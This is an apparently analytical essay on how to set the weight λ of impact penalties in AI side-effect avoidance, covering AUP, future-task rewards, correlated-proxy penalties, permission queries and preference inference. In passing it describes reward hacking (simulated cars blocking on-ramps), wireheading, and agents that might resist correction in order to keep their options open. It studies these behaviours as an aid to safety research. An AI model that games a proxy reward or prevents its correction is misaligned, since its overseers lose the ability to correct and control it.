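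The remark fits their description of design as a game with many rounds, in which designers specify a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct it. If a faulty reward sends a factory robot to the wrong place, the designers can redirect the robot in the next round. But if the robot breaks expensive equipment on the way, correcting the reward won't undo the damage. The penalty protects later rounds from mistakes in earlier ones, so its weight should depend on how likely those mistakes are.

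The coefficient λ should depend on how bad the reward's omissions are, as well as how likely they are. A designer who is certain that the reward leaves out scuffs on the carpet might still want a tiny λ, while one who sees a 1 percent chance that it leaves out something terrible might want a large one.

### Penalties and prior beliefs

Turner and colleagues compare λ to the regularization parameter in supervised learning, which sets the weight on a penalty that keeps a statistical model from fitting its data too closely. In ridge regression, for example, a statistician estimates a quantity w by minimizing the squared errors plus λw². This is equivalent to starting with the belief that w is probably close to zero. If that belief is a normal distribution with variance τ², and each measurement has noise with variance σ², the most probable value of w is the one that minimizes this sum with

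λ = σ²/τ²

Suppose σ² is 4 and τ² is 1, so λ = 4, and the statistician takes n direct measurements of w that average 10. The estimate is 10n/(n + 4). The penalty stays the same, but the data gradually outweigh it, so the estimate rises from 2 after one measurement to 5 after four and 9.6 after 96.

Lindner and colleagues use this comparison to build intuition about λ. In it, the impact measure encodes prior knowledge, and λ controls how far the agent may depart from it. But the comparison doesn't supply a value for λ. In ridge regression, both terms come from probabilities, so the two variances determine the weight. Task reward isn't a probability, and a belief about the world doesn't determine how much reward a unit of impact is worth. A statistician can also check λ by testing predictions on held-out data, but outside a toy world nobody has a record of the true reward to check against.

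An impact penalty also doesn't weaken automatically as evidence about people's goals accumulates. A designer could weaken it by lowering λ over time, so that a household robot starts with the dishes and takes on more disruptive jobs once it understands what people want. But evidence usually concerns particular things. If the robot learns that nobody wants the vase, it has a reason to be less careful with the vase, while a lower λ would make it less careful with everything. Evidence might also show that people mind damage more than the designer assumed, in which case λ should rise.

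Lindner and colleagues suggest using the penalty to decide when to collect evidence. If a plan has a high task reward and a high penalty, the agent could ask the designer for feedback instead of using λ to trade one off against the other.

### The expected cost of losing an option

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that people will next want something that requires an intact vase, such as flowers on the table, and that having it would be worth 5 units of task reward to them. Breaking the vase then causes an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units. The 0.1 is a belief, which a household's past requests might help to estimate, and the 5 is a valuation, because it depends on how much people value flowers on the table relative to a box on the other side of the room.

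In the four-plan example, the shortcut breaks the vase and earns 2 units more than the careful route. The robot takes the shortcut because the expected loss from breaking the vase is only 0.5 units. If the later use of the vase were worth 30 units, with the probability still at 0.1, the expected loss would be 3 units and the robot would take the careful route.

The broken vase has an impact of 2, so an ordinary impact penalty with λ = 0.25 would also subtract 0.5. But a 0.5 chance of losing something worth 1 unit would give the same λ. Someone who knows only λ can't tell whether the designer expected a likely small loss or an unlikely large one.

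### Acting before the objective is known

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turn this kind of calculation into a general model. In their model, a person knows the true reward function, while the agent has only a probability distribution over possible ones. At a later step the person reveals the true reward, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. One of their examples is an empty restaurant, which should prepare for a range of orders before the first customer arrives.

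They prove that the agent's best policy before the correction maximizes the sum of the reward it expects until then and its ability to pursue the true objective afterwards, both averaged over the possible reward functions. If the correction never comes, the agent should maximize the average reward. If every state looks equally good on average, the agent should only keep its options open.

The result is simpler if the person has the same probability p of revealing the true reward at each step. The agent can then act as if its reward in state s were

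average reward(s) − (p / (1 − p)) × average loss of attainable utility in s

where the loss is relative to having done nothing since the start, and the agent discounts later rewards by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. This has the form of an impact penalty with λ = p/(1 − p). If the designer expects the correction after t steps on average, p is 1/t. An expected wait of 10 steps gives a λ of about 0.11, and a wait of 100 steps gives about 0.01.

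In this model, λ depends on how soon people will correct the reward, while the probability distribution represents doubt about the reward. If the designer were certain of the true reward, λ would still be p/(1 − p), but the penalty would only encourage the agent to stay able to do its current task.

A smaller λ also doesn't mean that the agent becomes proportionally less careful about permanent damage. The penalty applies at every step until the correction, and a longer wait has more steps. If some damage permanently lowers the return available after the correction by 1 unit, its total expected cost is

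pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

With γ = 0.996, this is 0.96 for an expected wait of 10 steps and 0.71 for a wait of 100. The longer wait divides λ by 11 but reduces the penalty for the damage by only about a quarter.

Unlike AUP, the model treats a gain in ability as a benefit. It can do this because the agent's actions don't affect when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent that wants to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it. They also acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP or any other existing method from the model.

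Their experiments instead tested whether an AUP agent does well by the model's standard. They used two grid worlds from the earlier AUP tests, the one with the crate and one where a person walks back and forth across the agent's path. An AUP agent and an agent with no penalty each acted for 10 steps. The researchers then calculated how much reward each could earn from there under a newly revealed objective, and added the reward it had already earned under that objective. The table shows how much higher the AUP agent scored.

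| Objective revealed at step 10 | Crate world | World with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Random (average of 1,000) | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that objective | −2 | −20 |

The AUP agent did much better on the intended objective and only slightly worse on its opposite, so it had remained able to pursue either one. It scored higher on 78 percent of random objectives in the crate world but on only 49 percent in the other world, and the researchers don't know why.

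The values of 472 and 495 also depend on how many points the researchers chose to deduct for the side effect. The 2-point deduction apparently applies at every later step, which adds up to 2/(1 − 0.996) = 500. If they had deducted 0.2 instead, the advantage would have been roughly a tenth as large.

They didn't calculate λ from the time of the correction either. They set it to 0.01 and multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, or 0.004, which is equivalent to a λ of 2.5 with the original reward. AUP penalizes lasting damage only once, so their agent would give up about 2.5 units of the original reward to avoid damage with an expected loss of about 0.96 in the model.

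### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If the robot breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it for a dinner party. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for being able to do possible future tasks:

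λ · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do that task from state s. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and reaching it in n steps is worth γⁿ. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, because the paper treats 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends at any given step. The paper writes λ as β and describes it as the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, so λ is a valuation, and the beliefs are kept separately in F.

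They make every state equally likely to be the next goal. In the room with two vases that nobody can mend, people are then as likely to want both vases broken as both whole. With λ = 1 and little discounting, breaking the left vase lowers the agent's reward by 0.5, the same as its deviation under relative reachability. If the designer assigned probability 0.7 to the task that needs both vases whole and 0.1 to each of the others, breaking the left vase would lower the reward by 0.8.

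A reward for keeping future tasks possible, like a starting-state baseline, gives the agent a reason to take the sushi before the customer can eat it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents can complete it, and only when the slower one would finish, so it gets no credit for saving the sushi. They prove that in worlds without randomness, an agent with this extra reward and no task reward does best by following the baseline policy.

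The baseline excludes losses that would have happened anyway. This exclusion is a judgment about what the agent is responsible for, not a belief about what people will want. An agent that relied only on such beliefs might have a good reason to take the sushi if someone were likely to ask for it later.

In the experiments, agents that calculated the future-task reward exactly caused no side effects in three worlds with vases or boxes. Adding the baseline stopped them from interfering with the sushi, which they otherwise did in every episode. Agents rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state avoided the vase but still pushed a box into a corner, because they had to move it irreversibly to reach their goal. When a neural network estimated the future-task reward, agents caused an average of 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world and 1.04 in the hardest world, where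 agents without the extra reward caused 3.

To choose λ, the researchers tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90 percent of it with the neural network. This method puts the current task first and then makes the agent as cautious as possible, much like a rule with little or no slack. It doesn't estimate how important future tasks are. If the search had selected 100, the agent would have treated the next task as 100 times as important as the current one, even if nobody believed it was.

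### Estimating the weight from data

When a robot repeats the same kinds of job, its designer can measure present and future effort in the same units and leave out λ. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives an example with colored blocks. A robot that plans only for its current task moves an unwanted block into a blue area, then has to move it again when the next task needs that area. It can avoid this by including the expected effort of the next task in its plan and putting the block somewhere else at the start, which takes slightly more effort.

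*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) extends this to several robots that share a space. Each robot has a list of tasks with known probabilities, and a neural network estimates the expected cost of its next task from any arrangement of the room. The planner adds these estimates for all the robots to the cost of the current task and picks the plan with the lowest total. For example, a cleaning robot asked to clear a table washes a dirty bowl instead of leaving it on the counter, because otherwise the cook would have to ask for help later.

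This reduced total cost over long task sequences by 10.4 percent in a simulated home with two robots and by 20.5 percent in a restaurant with three, compared with planning that ignored later tasks. The method doesn't need a separate λ because every cost stands for time, but this means that a broken heirloom counts only as the extra work it causes the robots. The planner also counts only one future task for each robot, even if a broken bowl would interfere with a hundred.

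Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, come closest to calculating a coefficient from the degree of misspecification. They penalize the agent for behaving differently from an existing *base policy*, such as typical human driving, rather than for its impact. They define r as the correlation between the specified reward and the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. They then prove a lower bound on how much the agent improves the true reward, and maximizing that bound gives the penalty a weight of

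λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the specified reward under the base policy. If σ is 1, λ is 0.14 when r is 0.99, 0.44 when r is 0.9, and 0.87 when r is 0.5. The formula also takes care of the units of task reward, because doubling the reward doubles σ.

One of their experiments used a traffic simulation in which the specified reward was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. With the best penalty they found, it rose to −1,150.

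However, nobody can calculate r exactly without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients and reported results for the ones that earned the most true reward. A designer couldn't do this in practice, as Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They prepare the agent for the worst true reward consistent with r, which leads to a weight of √(1 − r²)/r on a slightly different penalty. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet, and they search for the value that gives the best worst-case result. The values they chose range from 0.3 to 0.9 across their five test environments.

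Both methods replace an unknown λ with an unknown r. This is some progress, because people could estimate r by judging a sample of the base policy's behavior. But even if r is known, preparing for the worst case instead of the average is still a choice about risk.

### What the designer still has to choose

Even a designer who knew the probability of every possible objective would have to decide how to scale them against each other. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct, and only the first gives any value to the vase. Multiplying the first by 10 doesn't change what an agent pursuing it would do, or how likely it is to be correct, but it makes the vase count ten times as much in the average of the two. The same problem arises when someone has to put several moral theories on a common scale.

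In the experiments on delayed correction, the random rewards were all between 0 and 1. Krakovna and colleagues made every future task worth 1. Both choices are conventions that give the possible objectives similar stakes. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a future task could have a higher weight because it is more likely or because it matters more to people. A single weight can combine likelihood and importance, but evidence about what people will probably ask for supports only the likelihood part.

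The discount factor, γ, also has a large effect. In the model with delayed correction, a permanent loss of 1 unit counted as an expected loss of 0.71 when the expected wait was 100 steps and γ was 0.996. With γ = 0.9, it would count as only 0.08. γ could partly express a belief, since Krakovna and colleagues treat it as the probability that the current task continues for another step. But they also use it to make a future task worth less if it takes longer to finish, which is a preference about time.

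Some harms don't affect later objectives. For example, a robot that runs a loud machine all night may leave every option intact by morning. In the model with delayed correction, the noise counts only if the average reward already includes it, so the designer has to know that people mind it.

The best reply is that these quantities are easier to estimate than λ, even if some are value judgments. People can say whether they would rather have the vase or get the box two minutes sooner, even if they don't know what a unit of attainable utility is worth. Designers can estimate how often a household uses the vase from its past requests, then check the forecast against later ones. They can then correct the probabilities and the stakes separately, which they can't do if they have only chosen λ.

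This works best for frequent tasks with modest stakes, as in the simulated restaurant. It works less well for rare disasters and for things people depend on but never ask for, such as breathable air, which a robot might not find mentioned in years of household requests.

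## Whether any way of setting the coefficient is free of value judgement

Every method of choosing λ so far has left somebody with a decision about what matters, such as when to stop lowering it or how much a future task is worth. This could be an accident of these particular methods, or it could follow from what λ does. The argument that it follows has four steps:

1. With a finite, positive λ, an agent that maximizes its score causes a side effect whenever doing so earns more extra task reward than λ times the extra impact.
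2. Any λ at which the agent is useful therefore allows some of these trades and forbids others.
3. Whether a trade is acceptable depends on how much the side effect matters to people.
4. So whoever sets λ, or writes the rule that produces it, either judges which trades are acceptable or leaves the answer to chance.

The first step of the argument is just the break-even rule. It fails only for agents that don't meet the rule's assumptions, such as one that hasn't learned to maximize its score or one that can keep its measured impact at zero. The later steps are open to more serious objections.

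### When a wide range of values works

For the few jobs an agent can do with no measured impact, the designer can make λ as large as they like without facing a trade. A more promising objection is that nobody needs to judge trades finely if the useful plans and the terrible ones are far apart. The box-moving robot takes the careful route at any λ between 1 and 8, and Turner's buffer guarantee describes when such a range must exist.

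In the AXRP interview, Krakovna said that lowering λ in steps assumes there is a broad range of values at which the agent does its job without side effects. She recalled finding such a range in the crate world, but was unsure whether more complex environments would have one. In practice, she expected designers to tune λ in simulations similar to the environment where they plan to use the agent.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a very broad range. Two agents in a grid world each have to build a box and leave, and both need the only key to the factory. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1. The first agent multiplies the second agent's reward by a "caring coefficient", which plays the role of λ, and adds the result to its own reward. The table shows what the first agent learns to do.

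| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's behavior | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 unit worse off and the second agent 90 units better off, so the break-even weight is 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting leaves the first agent another 8 units worse off and the second agent another 8 better off, so the next break-even weight is 1. Any weight between these two produces the same behavior, so a designer doesn't have to decide whether the second agent should count a tenth as much as the first or half as much.

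But the range is this wide because the researchers deducted 100 points from the second agent for failing to build its box. If they had deducted 10, the second agent would have received −33 whether or not it got the key back, and the first agent would have kept the key at every weight up to 1.125. The designer's freedom to choose the weight imprecisely therefore depends on an earlier judgement that failing to build a box is very bad.

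The same is true of the box-moving robot. The safe range for its coefficient is 1 to 8 if the owner minds losing the vase, and 0.5 to 8 if the owner doesn't. Someone has to decide which plans are reasonable and which are catastrophic. Almost everyone would agree about the worst plans, so this judgment is easy to rely on, but it is still a judgment about what matters.

### Protecting people's ability to pursue any goal

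A penalty might work without information about what people care about if catastrophes have something in common. Turner defended this idea in 2018 against an example from Rohin Shah. Shah imagined people valuing human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. He asked how an impact measure could allow AlphaGo in our world without any information about our values.

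Turner answered that a low-impact program could win at Go while leaving people able to beat it later, for example by switching it off. The program would permanently damage only a goal such as never losing even once, and Turner doubted that people's goals have this form. Turner thought that real catastrophes, unlike more benign changes, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals.

Another participant in the discussion suggested a goal that does have this form: never causing extreme suffering. Turner agreed that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, which he considered a separate problem. More generally, he said the aim was for people to be able to recover from anything bad the agent did. This is a weak answer for harms that end, because a person who has suffered terribly for a week may still have all the same options afterwards.

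Other harms may involve no unusual impact at any moment. One commenter imagined increasingly powerful AI systems making the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depend on them for everything and can no longer control where the world is heading. Each system might be doing roughly what people asked, so it's hard to see why an impact measure would assign more impact to the bad outcome than to the good one. Turner replied that limiting how much each agent can change the world would at least slow this down.

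Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task method cannot tell a good high-impact action from a bad one. They worry about drastic actions that people would want, since an AI that shares human goals might have to stop somebody from building a dangerous AI, perhaps by destroying the world's supply of AI chips. Schimpf and Fluri suggest learning people's values or asking for human feedback.

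Even a perfect measure of lost options would not determine λ. Suppose a plan finishes a delivery an hour sooner but makes everyone in a building slightly less able to do what they want for a day. The measure would give the size of that loss, but someone would still have to decide whether the hour is worth it.

### A rate that nobody intended

A designer can commit an agent to a trade-off without having an opinion about it. An engineer who copies λ = 0.67 from a published experiment may never have thought about vases, just as the staff behind the Human Development Index probably never chose the price it implies for a year of life. It seems wrong to say that these people made a value judgment, but the engineer's robot will still break a vase if the task reward for doing so is high enough and spare it otherwise.

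A designer can set the coefficient without consciously making a value judgment by rolling dice, keeping the software's default or picking a round number. But these methods give no reason to expect trades between task reward and harm that people would accept. A useful method would have to provide such a reason while still avoiding value judgment.

A designer can also borrow other people's judgments instead of relying on their own or on chance. For example, the penalty for breaking an object could be its replacement price. The designer then needs no opinion about any particular object, since the price already reflects what buyers think. This would work for a supermarket lamp but not for the water a widow kept from her husband's last bath, so somebody still has to decide where prices are a good guide.

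Other rules set λ using facts that don't depend on anyone's preferences, such as how soon people will correct the agent's reward or how much total ability the agent has. A designer can apply such a rule without considering how bad it would be to break a vase. But to explain why the resulting trades are acceptable, the designer has to say something about what people would gain and lose from them. The conclusion of the four-step argument should therefore be weakened slightly, to say that a designer needs a value judgment to justify λ but not to set it.

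### Objective, safe and useful

In 2018, Shah doubted impact measures themselves as well as λ. He thought it would be hard for any measure to be objective, safe and useful at the same time. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one leaves the AI able to do things for people. His standard for usefulness was low, requiring only that the AI could do most of what people already used AI for.

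It's easy to satisfy two of these three requirements: using no information about values, preventing catastrophes, and keeping the agent useful. Suppose the task reward lies between 0 and 1, doing nothing earns 0, and every other action has a penalty of 1.01. The agent never acts, because any other plan scores below zero. This penalty uses no information about values and prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe wherever inaction is safe, but it makes the agent useless. With no penalty at all, the agent is useful and the method still uses no information about values, but nothing prevents a catastrophe.

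Shah pointed out that the fixed penalty met every requirement on Turner's 2018 list except the one that a measure be a "natural kind", meaning roughly that it should capture a natural concept. Turner replied that this requirement counted too. Shah answered that people can disagree about what is natural, whereas the fixed penalty is plainly bad, so the list should also require that the AI be able to do things. Turner agreed that a measure should leave an agent able to do something, and explained that he had concentrated on preventing bad outcomes.

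Turner also said that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people. He suspected that AUP either couldn't do this or, for some choice of goal and plan, would allow a catastrophe, since the design might also help people build a dangerous AI.

Part of their disagreement was about what counts as using values. Turner expected AUP's sensitivity to shutdown to make agents avoid actions that people disapprove of, even though nobody had described people's values to the agents. Shah replied that the more AUP relied on this effect, the less value-agnostic it was. Turner is right that the designer doesn't have to specify those values, but the agent's behavior still depends on them, as Shah argued. Either way, λ determines how much task reward the agent will give up to avoid disapproval.

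Shah said he had not proved the three-way conflict, or argued for it strongly enough that everyone should mostly believe it. Turner warned that people often confuse "it really can't be done" with "I don't presently see how to do it", and thought that similar beliefs had already held back work on impact measures. Shah then restated the claim more modestly, as a challenge that any proposed measure should answer. In March 2019 he still expected a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two requirements.

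Krakovna took the same view in 2021, crediting it to Shah, and added that making a measure value-agnostic might not be very important.

Turner has urged more care before claiming that a problem requires information about values, because one definition may seem to need it while a different approach gets the same behavior without it. Turner's test is whether the same reasoning would wrongly show that the easy version of wireheading needs such information. Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal. A designer can remove the simplest incentive for this by having the agent evaluate plans with its current reward function, whatever that function rewards.

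This warning is a strong objection to claims about the impact measure, since somebody may find a better one, but a weaker objection to the argument about λ, which doesn't depend on any particular measure. Turner himself thought, with low confidence, that a method could have two of three features: large effects, no need for a ready-made description of the world, and few or no assumptions about values. A method could then have small good effects with almost no information about values, but people would still have to decide how small those effects should be.

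### How much information the designer needs

Turner also argued that building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require a full specification of human values. This seems right for λ. If the impact measure already weighs side effects in the right proportions, knowing the right exchange rate for one trade may be enough to set it. Suppose breaking the vase adds 2 units of impact, and its owner would give it up for exactly 6 units of task reward. Then λ should be 3, which also settles every other trade.

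The owner can help set λ by choosing between outcomes, without naming a number. If they prefer the careful route to having the robot do nothing, λ should be below 8, and if they prefer it to the shortcut, λ should be above 1. Suppose the designer begins with no idea where λ belongs between 0.001 and 1,000. If the designer asks each time about a trade near the geometric middle of the remaining range, the first answer reduces the ratio of the upper end to the lower from a million to about 1,000, and the second reduces it to about 32. After five answers, the upper end is about 1.5 times the lower one.

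The answers can also show that the impact measure is wrong. Suppose the owner would refuse to lose a vase, with an impact of 2, for 2 units of task reward, so λ should be above 1. They would accept losing a lamp, with an impact of 4, for the same reward, so λ should be below 0.5. No λ fits both answers, so the designer has to change how the measure weighs lamps and vases. If every kind of side effect has the wrong weight, the designer needs a separate number for each.

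Krakovna suggested describing the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences that people's preferences depend on. Such a description would fall between a few numbers and a full account of human values. If someone likes green vases more than red ones, it has to include color, but it can leave out the exact positions of the molecules. She hoped that a household robot would learn suitable categories while learning to do tasks for people, though she hadn't tried to build this. The robot would then have learned from people which differences matter, but not how much each one matters.

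Schimpf and Fluri argue that people can give reliable values to only a small share of the world's possible states, so a general rule, such as an impact penalty, has to protect the rest. A designer can use the answers to a few questions about vases and lamps to set λ, and the penalty then extends those answers to things nobody asked about. How well this works depends on whether the impact measure gives those things roughly the right weight.

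### Asking which things may change

Some methods replace λ with permissions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) sorts the features of an environment into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the last group alone until the user gives permission.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route would dirty a clean carpet. Slower routes involve moving boxes that might contain something fragile, or opening a door. The robot first works out which unknown features it could have a reason to change, so it doesn't bother the user about a box that is out of the way. It may then ask one question about a limited number of features.

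The robot asks the question that minimizes its worst-case regret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can earn 10 by dirtying the carpet, 9 by moving a box and 5 by a route it knows is safe, and may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids dirtying it but would have allowed moving the box, so the robot earns 5 instead of 9, a regret of 4. If it asks about the box, the worst-case regret is 5, so it asks about the carpet. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, the researchers' algorithm chose questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and ran much faster when the robot could ask about several carpets at once.

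This method needs no coefficient, and the user makes the value judgments openly. But a yes or no answer can't depend on how much the robot gains. If the user says the carpet may get dirty, the robot will dirty it to save a single step, and if the user says no, it won't do so even to save an hour. In effect, the exchange rate for each feature is either zero or infinite. The user could give conditional answers, such as that a door may be open as long as the robot closes it before finishing, but each condition gives the robot more to ask about.

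Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that has no plan it knows to be safe. They try to minimise the number of side effects it must ask about before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) also relies on people, proposing that a robot learn about side effects from user feedback. The robot may, for example, push a box over a rug without knowing that anyone minds.

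### Inferring preferences from a room

People may also have shown what they want without being asked. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If Alice has been walking around a room for a long time and its vase is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm simulates how Alice might have acted under different reward functions and looks for the one that best explains the room's present state.

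In small test worlds, the robot used this information to avoid a vase and a moving toy train. It also learned to keep the train running, which its task reward left out. One of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted it to run and gave it the other battery. Relative reachability counted use of the battery as a side effect. An agent with that penalty used the battery only when the task reward included the train and the penalty had a small weight.

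The method fails where Alice's behavior provides no evidence of her preferences. In one test, the robot knew where Alice had started, and the vase was nowhere near her route. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from the unbroken vase and broke it. People also want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so a robot that explains the world by human effort wouldn't infer that they want it.

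Even when the inference succeeds, the designer needs an exchange rate. The inferred reward is usually higher when the robot leaves things as they are, but the robot has to change something to earn the task reward. Shah and colleagues added the two rewards after multiplying the task reward by a weight, which they tuned. This weight is 1/λ in the notation used here. They also tried a method that looks more principled, in which they started with the belief that Alice's true reward is close to the one she specified, then updated it using the state of the room.

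This removes λ from the formula, but the designer now has to choose how strong the initial belief is. The stronger it is, the closer the robot stays to its instructions and the less the state of the room influences it. Shah and colleagues point out that the belief is also predictably wrong, because Alice gives an instruction when she wants something to change. The two methods performed about equally well.

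Inference can work without a weight when the inferred preference fills a gap in the instruction. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a robot is given instructions it can carry out in several ways, such as "Prepare an apple", and infers from earlier demonstrations which way the person prefers. A weight becomes necessary when following the instruction would damage something else the person cares about.

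### Putting a weight on other people's welfare

The caring coefficients of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are explicit exchange rates. In another of their examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 units of reward whenever someone walks through it. With a weight of 0 on the owner's reward, the first agent cuts through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 units to build a fence, which forces another agent to take a longer path.

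These weights are easier to understand and dispute than a λ on lost reachability, because they set how much one party's losses count against another's. But the numbers still depend on units, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents' rewards may have very different scales and that appropriate weights may be hard to determine. They also assume that the agent already has probabilities for what others want, and don't address how it would get them.

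The designer also has to choose how to combine people's interests. In one test, which keeps the weights the same throughout, an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the next agent, whose identity it doesn't know. If the agent cares about the average outcome, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it cares about the worst outcome, it reduces the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was.

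### Leaving the rate open

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, doubts that a better formula for combining objectives would help. Eckersley finds "a version of the exchange rate problem" in fixed exchange rates, curved tradeoffs and a "parliament" in which different ethical theories vote. For example, a fixed rate between total and average wellbeing might seem sensible for today's population, but the average might hardly count if the population became much larger. Learning the objective from people doesn't remove the conflict between objectives either, because people's own choices reflect it.

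Eckersley proposes that an AI making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about its objective, so that it sometimes can't rank two outcomes. A designer could apply this to λ by giving the agent a range instead of a number. Suppose the box-moving robot treats one plan as better than another only if it scores higher at every λ from 0.7 to 3. The careful route then ranks above both doing nothing and the catastrophe. The robot can't rank the careful route against the shortcut, because their order changes at λ = 1, so it asks the owner about the vase.

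An agent that can't rank its options could do something other than ask. Eckersley also lists doing nothing, choosing at random, treating the options as equally good and searching for a clearly better one, and considers none of them ideal. The designer has to choose both the response and the range. If the range ran from 0.4 to 10, the robot could no longer rank the careful route above either doing nothing or the catastrophe, and would have to ask about those too. A designer who wants the robot to ask fewer questions has to narrow the range, which means deciding some of the trades in advance.
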